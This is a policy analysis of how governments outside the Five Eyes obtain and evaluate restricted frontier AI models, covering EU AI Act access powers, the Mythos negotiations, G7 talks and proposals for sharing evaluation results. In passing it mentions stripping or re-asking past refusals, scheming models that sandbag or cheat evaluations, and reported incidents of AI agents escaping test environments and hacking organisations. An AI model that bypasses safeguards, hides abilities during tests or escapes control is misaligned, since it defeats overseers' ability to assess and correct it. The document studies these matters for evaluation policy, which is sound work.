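A state that tests alone also avoids two of the problems in the Network exercises. If it has the weights, it can often remove a model's trained refusals, though it may not need to. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose occasional refusals it overcame by asking again. The state can also keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers. Japan's intelligence agencies, for instance, could help write questions about the groups that worry them most, and no developer or ally would see them.

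The cost depends on how the state runs the model. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models used for comparison. But to use those services, the state would have to send the test questions to a Chinese company. Hosting a model privately takes much more equipment. The Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill three terabytes of memory, or 16 processors with 192 gigabytes each, and the model would need more memory to run.

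A state can learn less about the safeguards on closed models by testing open-weight ones. Outside evaluators found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading models in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A state that found GLM-5.2 easy to misuse could not conclude that ChatGPT was equally easy to misuse. The estimates above of how far open-weight models trail the frontier also cover only hacking, so the gap in biology may be smaller or larger.

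The delay matters most when a new model can do something no earlier one could. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete UK AISI's hardest simulated network, presumably Zero Energy, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed. A government testing only open-weight models would have missed that advance. If that government finds a danger in an open-weight model, it can warn hospitals and power companies, but by then anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't recall the model.

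## Can outside states get access to restricted models by law or by agreement?

The European Union can now demand access to AI models by law, but it has not announced any use of that power. So far, outside governments have gained more access by asking for it. Japan's government received Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, and the EU's cyber-security agency was testing Mythos 5 by September. Both obtained the models for cyber defence, and there is no sign that they also received threat intelligence or help from experienced testers.

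### What can the EU demand?

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. Developers' duties began in August 2025. However, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

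*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to test a model if the developer's own answers are not enough to show whether it is obeying the Act. The office may also test a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It must first consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, and it may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request that sets out its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

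*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. If those employees can use a version without safeguards, the Commission could presumably ask for that too. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. European testers therefore have stronger rights on paper than UK AISI, which has to negotiate for such terms.

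In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. UK AISI has no power to delay a release.

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amending law took effect on 27 July and gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 92, so the power to demand access appears unchanged.

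### Has the Commission used these powers?

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models carry "systemic risk" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they give outside evaluators (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She would not name the companies. In October the Commission also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems had got out of control and carried out several cyber attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

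These requests could later lead to an evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the system, because the office can't judge whether developers are complying without knowing what their models can do. But by early December, four months after enforcement began, the Commission had not announced a model evaluation or a formal demand for access.

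The AI Office may not have enough people to do many evaluations. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team was well under half the size of UK AISI. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The office can bring in outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, to advise on model testing, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU can therefore draw on expertise in Britain without any arrangement with British intelligence.

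Using the powers also carries political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission might face a similar reaction if it demanded the weights of an American model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, argued for acting early anyway, because the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape the years that followed.

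### Where the law stops

The Act's biggest gap is unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a developer uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, points out that the duties to test models and report serious incidents also apply only if a developer places a model on the EU market. The Commission may therefore have no authority over a model that exists only inside a laboratory, however dangerous it is.

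The cyber attacks of 2026 made this a practical problem. The European Commission was looking into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If the Act does not, the EU has no right to run the kind of pre-deployment test that developers have voluntarily let UK AISI run.

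Mythos falls between a laboratory model and a public one. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, at $25 per million input tokens (the small units of text that a model reads). If Anthropic sold that access to a European bank, it would arguably have placed the model on the European market. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* described the Act in June as having "no mechanism" to compel an American company to share its most powerful model. This is too strong for a model already on sale in Europe, since a developer that refuses access can be fined, but it is probably right for a model that its developer keeps out of Europe.

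A company could also face conflicting orders. If the Commission's powers had been in force in June, when Washington barred foreigners from Mythos 5, the Commission could have ordered Anthropic to give European officials access while the US Commerce Department ordered it not to. Anthropic would probably have obeyed its own government and withdrawn the model from Europe. The Commission's strongest threat, to keep a model off the European market, would have had little effect because Washington had already cut off European customers.

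The law also does little to give testers the other things they need. It applies to developers, so it gives the EU no claim on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark or on American knowledge of foreign weapons programmes. The Commission could ask developers what they have recorded about criminals' use of chatbots, which is useful information about threats that can be shared without an intelligence agency's approval. It would depend on the member states' own agencies for anything secret, because the EU treaties leave national security to national governments.

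France could contribute more than most because it has its own nuclear weapons, and therefore scientists with clearances who could write and mark questions about weapon design without American data. But French officials would have to decide whether to share anything with the AI Office, and they might prefer to run the tests themselves.

Recruiting experienced testers may also be difficult. The July regulation requires the Commission to check whether an outside expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The check protects against conflicts of interest, but the people who know unreleased models best have often worked with their developers.

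### Who asked for Mythos, and what did they get?

European and Japanese officials asked for Mythos soon after Anthropic announced it in April. The table shows the outcomes for the main government bodies and Japan's banks.

| Body | Known request | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's government | Access expected by 22 May | Mythos, by 2 June |
| Japan's three largest banks | Meeting with the US Treasury secretary on 12 May | Mythos for several financial institutions, by 2 June |
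| EU cyber-security agency (ENISA) | Commission talks with Anthropic from soon after April's announcement | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, by 10 September |
| EU AI Office | Talks with Anthropic by 6 May | None known |

Japan got a quick response to its request. On 12 May, officials from its three largest banks met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, in Japan. The American side said it would look favourably on giving the banks Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a person with direct knowledge of the plan to give them access. By 22 May, the plan also included the Japanese government, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026).

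On 2 June, three weeks after the meeting, Anthropic announced that it had given access to about 150 more companies and organisations in over 15 countries. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that these included her government and several financial institutions (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). At least 11 of the countries must have been outside the Five Eyes, even if all five members were on the list. South Korea and India may have been among those 11 or more.

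Japan went through finance officials to seek access to Mythos, with no visible role for intelligence ties. The American side said it was considering whether to grant access, which suggests that Washington already had some influence over who received Mythos before the June executive order. Both the company and the Treasury therefore had a say in requests from friendly governments.

The EU's request took much longer. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states called for access because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments used. The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times in the weeks after the model's announcement. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* states that in early May Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly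 because it came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the parliament on 6 May that her own talks with the company had not produced access.

Competition between developers helped the Europeans. While the talks with Anthropic had stalled, OpenAI offered the Commission a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the company was also contacting member states. The Commission warned that it would use its new legal powers from August to get Mythos "if needed".

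Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic made this offer two months before the EU could legally demand anything, though the approaching deadline may have encouraged the offer.

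The two sides then had to agree on terms. ENISA needed a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* noted that they also discussed how much access the American company would have to EU systems. Concern about that access is reasonable, because a model that searches a government's software for weaknesses may leave a record of them on its developer's servers.

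On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber and its latest model, GPT-6 Astra. About 100 days had passed since Anthropic's offer, and the delay had both American and European causes. The American ban on foreign access lasted for 18 of those days, and after Washington lifted it on 30 June, Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

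ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. It can look for flaws in European software, which will teach it something about the model's hacking ability. In a full evaluation, testers would also try to break the model's safeguards or ask it about biological weapons. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also withheld from UK AISI.

The AI Office has no announced access to Mythos. One reason may be that it also enforces the law, which RUSI notes makes developers reluctant to open their models to it. ENISA can't fine a company for what it finds, so Anthropic takes less risk in giving it a model.

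Europe's exclusion may have mattered less for defence than some politicians feared. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the parliament that companies were successfully fixing flaws with "less sophisticated" models already on the market. His argument is much weaker for evaluation, because testers need access to a new model to find out what it can do.

To make future access easier, the Commission is writing a plan with ENISA for structured access to advanced models, and it expects to have a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten the next negotiation if it meets developers' security standards, but the Commission would still need a developer's consent or a legal ground for demanding the model.

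### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after Washington barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models. The scheme might have offered a way round the restrictions, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Its stated aim was to strengthen cyber defence against rivals such as China.

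Whether access goes to countries or companies matters for testing. A bank with Mythos could fix its own software, but it would have no duty to tell its government what the model could do. Only a scheme that named government testing bodies as recipients would add to a state's evaluation capacity.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that sharing was in both sides' interest because "our financial systems are interconnected". An attack on a European bank through a flaw that only Americans knew about could also harm American banks. According to The National, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted "intensive co-ordination" with Washington and said that all countries should have access to the technology's potential. He added that Europe needed to catch up.

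The American position is harder to establish. Trump attended the lunch at which leaders and company heads discussed AI, and diplomats described the talks as "delicate and evolving". His executive order of 2 June already used the term "trusted partners", but it put the US government ahead of them. Bessent's response to the Japanese banks suggests the administration was willing to approve some allies case by case, a much smaller concession than a general right for all G7 members would have been.

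Washington has a reason to share, because if allies stop relying on American models, American companies lose customers and Washington loses influence. RUSI argues that sudden cut-offs push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and points out that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral had already begun work on a European alternative to Mythos.

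RUSI found that the summit's talks on access produced nothing conclusive. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cyber-security experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. There has been no sign of a working scheme since then. Britain is both a G7 member and America's closest intelligence ally, so a scheme that protected any trusted partner should have spared UK AISI the White House's request in September.

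ENISA's access to Mythos 5 could be a delayed result of the Evian talks, but the Commission attributed the access to its own work with Anthropic. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have considerable influence over whether the group returns to the idea.

In Paris on 29 May, G7 digital ministers agreed to begin discussions with members of the International Network on making AI risk assessments easier to compare (G7, 2026). This could help a French or Japanese official understand a British test result, but it would not give either of them access to a model to test.

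### Coalitions without Washington

On 28 April, soon after Britain's test of Mythos, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI. The only specific product she promised was guidance on good evaluation practice, which the International Network completed in July.

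Kendall was careful to add that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to the five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Her caution reflected the fact that Britain could teach its partners how to test a model like Mythos but could not give them the model.

Canada took the lead in September. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a group of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety, as the Cabinet Office recorded in October. Three days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. The Cabinet Office does not say that either event gave participants models or test material. Both look like efforts to build political support for controls, which might eventually strengthen a shared demand for access.

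The October agreement between Britain and Canada goes further by including a plan to develop common security standards that each government can recognise. If other middle powers adopted these standards, a developer could meet one set of rules for protecting its model and then deal with several governments. That would answer one of the companies' main objections to testing by many countries.

A coalition that included the EU could draw on stronger assets, combining the EU's legal right to demand access to models on its market with Britain's expertise in testing them. The Commission could appoint British specialists as independent experts, though UK AISI's agreements with developers might raise doubts about whether its staff qualify under the July regulation. The Act requires confidentiality, so the British experts could not freely share the results in Britain.

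### Did outsiders do worse than the smaller Five Eyes members?

The table compares what each route supplied in 2026, with Five Eyes membership for reference.

| Route | Access to models | Threat knowledge | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deep on paper for models on the EU market, with no known demand | Possibly developers' records of misuse | Outside experts whom the Commission appoints |
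| Request to a developer | Mythos for Japan, and three models for ENISA | Only what the developer chooses to share | None known |
| G7 trusted partners | None known | None known | None known |
| Middle-power coalition | None known | Possible, through members' own agencies | Possible, with Britain as the main source |
| Five Eyes membership | No right to any model | Intelligence reports, subject to originator control | Exchanges between intelligence agencies |

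France, Germany, Italy and Japan are the G7 members outside the alliance. Japan's government received Mythos within two months of the model's announcement, which is better access to restricted models than the public record shows for Canada, Australia or New Zealand. France, Germany and Italy have access only indirectly, through an EU agency that may not be free to pass on what it learns. Canada is in a similar position because it depends on what Britain can tell it.

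This comparison could be unfair to the three alliance members. Anthropic's June expansion covered more than 15 countries and may well have included Canadian or Australian organisations. By September the programme had also admitted NATO, to which Canada belongs. But this would not show that the Five Eyes alliance had helped, because Anthropic was offering the same access to countries outside it.

The smaller Five Eyes members probably know more about threats than states outside the alliance do. A Canadian official can receive an American report on foreign hackers through an established channel, while a German or Japanese official usually needs a separate arrangement. These reports help an evaluator only if the evaluator also has a model to test.

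Economic weight may explain the differences in access better than intelligence ties do. Japan has some of the world's largest banks, and the EU is a market that developers don't want to lose, so both had commercial leverage when they asked. New Zealand, whose diplomats recommended a similar approach in June, has far less.

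## How much should the alliance's evaluators share with others?

A state that can't get a restricted model has to rely on what British and American testers choose to tell it. Two research proposals, from 2024 and 2025, set out what those testers should share. One bases the decision on how much harm a leak would do, and the other on whether the recipient can keep a secret. Neither uses Five Eyes membership as the criterion. The case for secrecy is strongest for private test questions and methods of attack, and much weaker for general warnings and the test scores of models already on sale.

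### What Thurnherr would share

The British and American institutes know more than the rest of the International Network because the leading developers work in their countries. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the institutes share information with the whole Network by default if it contains nothing sensitive or proprietary and if leaking it could not help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. If information clearly fails either condition, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still share it with individual trusted allies. They should decide less certain cases one by one.

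| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, results for released models, risk estimates and forecasts |
| Withhold from the Network | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, developers' technical secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

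Thurnherr argues that sharing is in the two institutes' own interest. If governments agree on standards, developers don't have to satisfy conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other institutes can also contribute useful research sooner if they know what the leaders have already tried. However, most companies hand over models voluntarily and might stop if their secrets reached competitors. Leaks could also help criminals, who could use a detailed testing method to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

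Thurnherr acknowledges that these categories are too broad, since results on some subjects may be far more sensitive than results on others. The line between released and unreleased models has also blurred. Claude Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations. Under a strict reading of the proposal, UK AISI would have withheld its results from the Network until the model was publicly available, but it published findings within six days.

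### Warning other governments before release

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that other institutes should hear about dangerous abilities much earlier. They wrote the paper at Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Their "zoning taxonomy" starts from a red line, a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and works back through the simpler skills a model must have before it can cross that line. They compare the model to a thief, who can't break into a vault without knowing how to open locks and can't open locks without good hand-eye coordination.

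In their example of scheming, an early skill is the ability to reason about being overseen. A later one is "sandbagging", or hiding an ability during a test. At the red line, the model can cheat an evaluation without anyone noticing. A skill's zone depends on how close it is to the red line.

Developers would report a skill to a government institute as soon as their own tests detected it. The institute would protect the information more strictly in each successive zone, classifying it if necessary. It would also warn its foreign counterparts if they could keep the warning secure.

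Pistillo and Stix cite the Five Eyes, in a footnote that also mentions NATO, to show that governments can exchange secrets safely. They give as much weight to the precedents of bank regulators, police forces and disease-control agencies. They borrow most directly from the American marking "REL TO FVEY", which they suggest adapting as "REL TO AISI" for cleared staff at AI testing bodies. The resulting group would differ from the alliance, since it could include Japan and Kenya but not New Zealand, which has no testing body.

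For readers who can't see a full report, Pistillo and Stix suggest "tearlines", which intelligence agencies already use. A tearline is a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without revealing its sources or methods. The American nuclear agency did something similar when it wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could read.

The taxonomy gives useful warning only if models acquire the skills some time apart. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, suggests that abilities can increase sharply between two models, so a new model may enter several zones at once. Testers could look for smaller steps by testing a model at intervals during training, but they would need much closer access than developers usually give.

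### One finding under both schemes

Suppose an American developer gives UK AISI an unreleased model four weeks before launch. The testers write a prompting procedure that gets the model past the alarms on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. No earlier model managed this more than once. The testers judge that a model needs this skill to cross the agreed red line, which is taking over a well-defended network unaided.

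| Recipient | Thurnherr's proposal | Zoning taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| American centre | The result before launch, if Britain decides to share it bilaterally | The result within days, if the centre can protect it |
| Canadian and Australian institutes | The same, or possibly the score after launch | The result within days, if they can protect it |
| Other Network members | Possibly the score after launch | The result within days if they can protect it, otherwise perhaps a short warning |
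| New Zealand | Nothing through the Network | Nothing through the testing bodies |

Under Thurnherr's proposal, most of the Network would hear nothing for four weeks. UK AISI might then share the score but would probably withhold the prompting procedure, because an attacker could use it. Under the zoning taxonomy, Kenya's institute could learn from a tearline that a coming model can evade common network alarms. Kenyan banks could use those weeks to strengthen their monitoring without knowing the model's name or the procedure.

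The EU AI Office might qualify for the full result sooner than some other members, because the EU has agreements with both Britain and the United States on protecting classified information. The office is also a regulator, so Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between its testers and its enforcement staff.

New Zealand would have to rely on the intelligence alliance, through which GCHQ could warn the GCSB. In every case, the developer's contract with UK AISI could forbid sharing before launch. Pistillo and Stix recognise that companies may object to sensitive information crossing borders, and propose that the recipients strengthen their security.

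### RUSI's framework for secure access

In May 2026, RUSI published a framework for giving outside testers secure access to closed models. Hurel and colleagues based it on three workshops and advice from 39 experts, with support from Google. They wrote it for evaluation companies and independent researchers rather than governments, but a government institute has to reassure developers about many of the same dangers.

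The framework uses three levels of access. At AL1, or "black-box" access, testers can only prompt the model and read its answers. AL2, or "grey-box" access, gives them a partial view of the model's workings and can include fine-tuning. AL3, or "white-box" access, gives them everything, including the training data and the model's weights. Deeper access generally makes a risk assessment more accurate but increases the amount of sensitive information that could be stolen.

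RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates the risks of each kind of access. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes little to the attack. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

| What the tester can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure |
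|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Medium | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Read its internal workings | High | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change its internal workings | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| See test data and results | – | Low | Medium | Low | High |

In the matrix, changing a model's internal workings carries the greatest overall risk, while questioning the model and seeing test data or results carry the least. Results are still rated high for accidental exposure, because a careless tester could reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers. The matrix therefore suggests that a government adds less risk by sending an ally its results than by helping the ally get deep access to the model. It can't show how much less, because the ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

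Sharing a model risks exposing it by accident. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. To prevent such leaks, the framework recommends measures such as secure computing environments, login credentials that expire automatically, security training and a duty to report breaches. None of these requires an intelligence alliance, so a Japanese institute could adopt them as easily as a Canadian one.

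Hurel and colleagues' main recommendations are to agree on common terms for levels of access, develop shared security standards, and revise both as evidence accumulates. They also urge that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety. Common standards would help states outside the alliance most, because those states have no established way to show a developer that they can protect its model.

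### Reasons to keep tests and results secret

One control RUSI recommends, logging and reviewing test sessions, helps a developer catch anyone trying to copy its model but conflicts with the testers' need for secrecy, because the logs would also contain the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both sides need privacy. Evaluators need it partly to protect "held-out" questions, which they keep from developers. Sharing those questions with the whole Network would add to the risk of a leak.

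As a partial answer, Thurnherr proposes that institutes share testing software by default and take more care with detailed test methods. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of the research tools behind its evaluations, adding to the Inspect software it had already published. An ally with these tools can write its own questions, so the two governments have independent tests instead of copies of the same one. A state without the staff to write good questions could instead ask an ally to run a private test and send back only the score.

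Results can also guide misuse. Thurnherr warns that a leaked result might point a rival state or a criminal towards research they hadn't thought promising. Pistillo and Stix add that news of an unreleased model's abilities could push competing developers to cut corners on safety as they try to catch up. Pistillo and Stix's tearlines address the first concern well, because a warning can leave out the method. They do less about the second, because competitors would react to news of the ability itself.

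The British government already publishes general findings. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report summarises two years of tests, and the government said it published the report to strengthen transparency and build trust. Biology findings are harder to share, because even reporting that a model explains a particular laboratory step well could help someone do harm. That may be why UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024.

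Developers also have to trust an institute to protect what they give it. The UK government says UK AISI's close relationships with AI companies let it help fix weaknesses before models came into wide use. Thurnherr fears that careless sharing would damage such relationships. This is the most convincing reason for Britain to keep results secret before a launch, because no British law requires developers to provide access. The argument is weaker in the EU, which can now demand access to models on its market. It is also weaker everywhere once a model is on sale and competitors can test it.

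Developers also have reasons to want more sharing. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British and American testing bodies lacked common standards. The two governments can't agree on standards without telling each other how they test. Companies may therefore welcome governments sharing their methods but oppose them sharing company secrets, a distinction similar to Thurnherr's.

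### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check an evaluation result that hasn't been shared with them. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that US intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems and that the model had found weaknesses within hours. The report relied on one unnamed official, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the official had not said the model exploited the weaknesses that quickly, and that a more dramatic version of the story was spreading faster than the accurate one. An ally that knew only the public account could not tell how serious the weaknesses were or how much help the model had.

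Publishing evaluations exposes poor ones to criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that UK AISI faulted many scheming evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Secret evaluations could have the same faults, and far fewer people could notice them.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that allies can check one another's work in private. The marking that Pistillo and Stix propose would let cleared staff at several institutes read the same report. Private checking can work. In the Network's first exercise, three teams compared their code and found errors in a test. But a small group with the same software and habits may miss the same problems. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture" in which nobody repeats anyone else's work. Allied reviewers would therefore do better to run their own tests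 than to only read each other's reports.

States outside the alliance also face the dangers that its tests reveal. Pistillo and Stix base their international warning system on the argument that progress in one region may create risks in others. A model that can break into a British bank can break into a Kenyan one, and Kenya has no say over the model's release. Thurnherr adds that the countries with the best information may face resentment if others think they are neglecting a responsibility to prevent harm.

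The usual objection to wider sharing is that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, a risk that Thurnherr also accepts. If each government independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% when the four Five Eyes members of the Network hold it (1 − 0.98⁴) and about 18% when all ten members do. The extra risk is easy to justify for a general warning, which would help six more members prepare and do little harm if it leaked, but hard to justify for a working jailbreak, because a single leak could help attackers everywhere.

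The figures are also based on the assumption that every government is equally careful. A well-run institute in Singapore might be safer than a careless one inside the alliance. This is a reason to judge recipients by their security, as Pistillo and Stix propose, rather than by membership.

### Software flaws that agencies may want to keep

Intelligence agencies sometimes have their own reason to keep findings secret. When testers run a model on real software, it may find a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. If the testers report the flaw, the maker can protect everyone who uses the software, but an agency can use the flaw to break into a foreign network if it stays secret.

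Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the United States was among the earliest and most prolific users of such flaws. But the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. The government decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh defence against espionage. According to OODA Loop, the departments of Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security might favour disclosure, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want to keep a flaw secret.

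Because of these leanings, it matters which agency runs an evaluation. The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA's director the leading role over Commerce, and so gave more influence over testing to an agency with more reason to keep flaws secret. Sharing within the alliance wouldn't solve the problem. If the NSA told GCHQ about a flaw in software that British hospitals use, GCHQ would need the NSA's consent before warning the maker, under the rule of originator control.

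Civil liberties groups have long wanted agencies to review every security flaw individually, publish regular reports and disclose each flaw after a short time. Fortune (2016) reported that Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, both former intelligence staff, called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". The stock of undisclosed flaws may also have been smaller than critics feared. Healey estimated at the time, with "moderate confidence", that the NSA held only dozens of exploitable flaws.

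AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that agencies could choose to keep secret. In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reported that Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expects "a real equity conversation" over such discoveries. Adamski argued that an agency that exploits a flaw abroad must also be able to defend against it at home.

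Yet AI may also make flaws less worth keeping secret. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) argues that faster discovery could reduce the pool of flaws available to governments. If outsiders have a 1% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, it has an 89% chance of staying secret for a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, that falls to 28%. An agency then gives up less by reporting the flaw and puts its own country in more danger by keeping it secret. However, the agency might also use each flaw sooner, before anyone fixes it.

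The US government has set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense run it jointly, so two departments that might favour disclosure have a say. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

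Keeping intelligence agencies away from the models is unrealistic. Uren (2026) argues in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to models from every American AI company, because nobody can be sure which company will lead. A civilian institute could instead promise to tell software makers about every real flaw it finds in their products during testing. In Britain, that promise would mean much more if GCHQ made it too. The agency reportedly gained access to Mythos through UK AISI, so it could find the same flaws and not report them.
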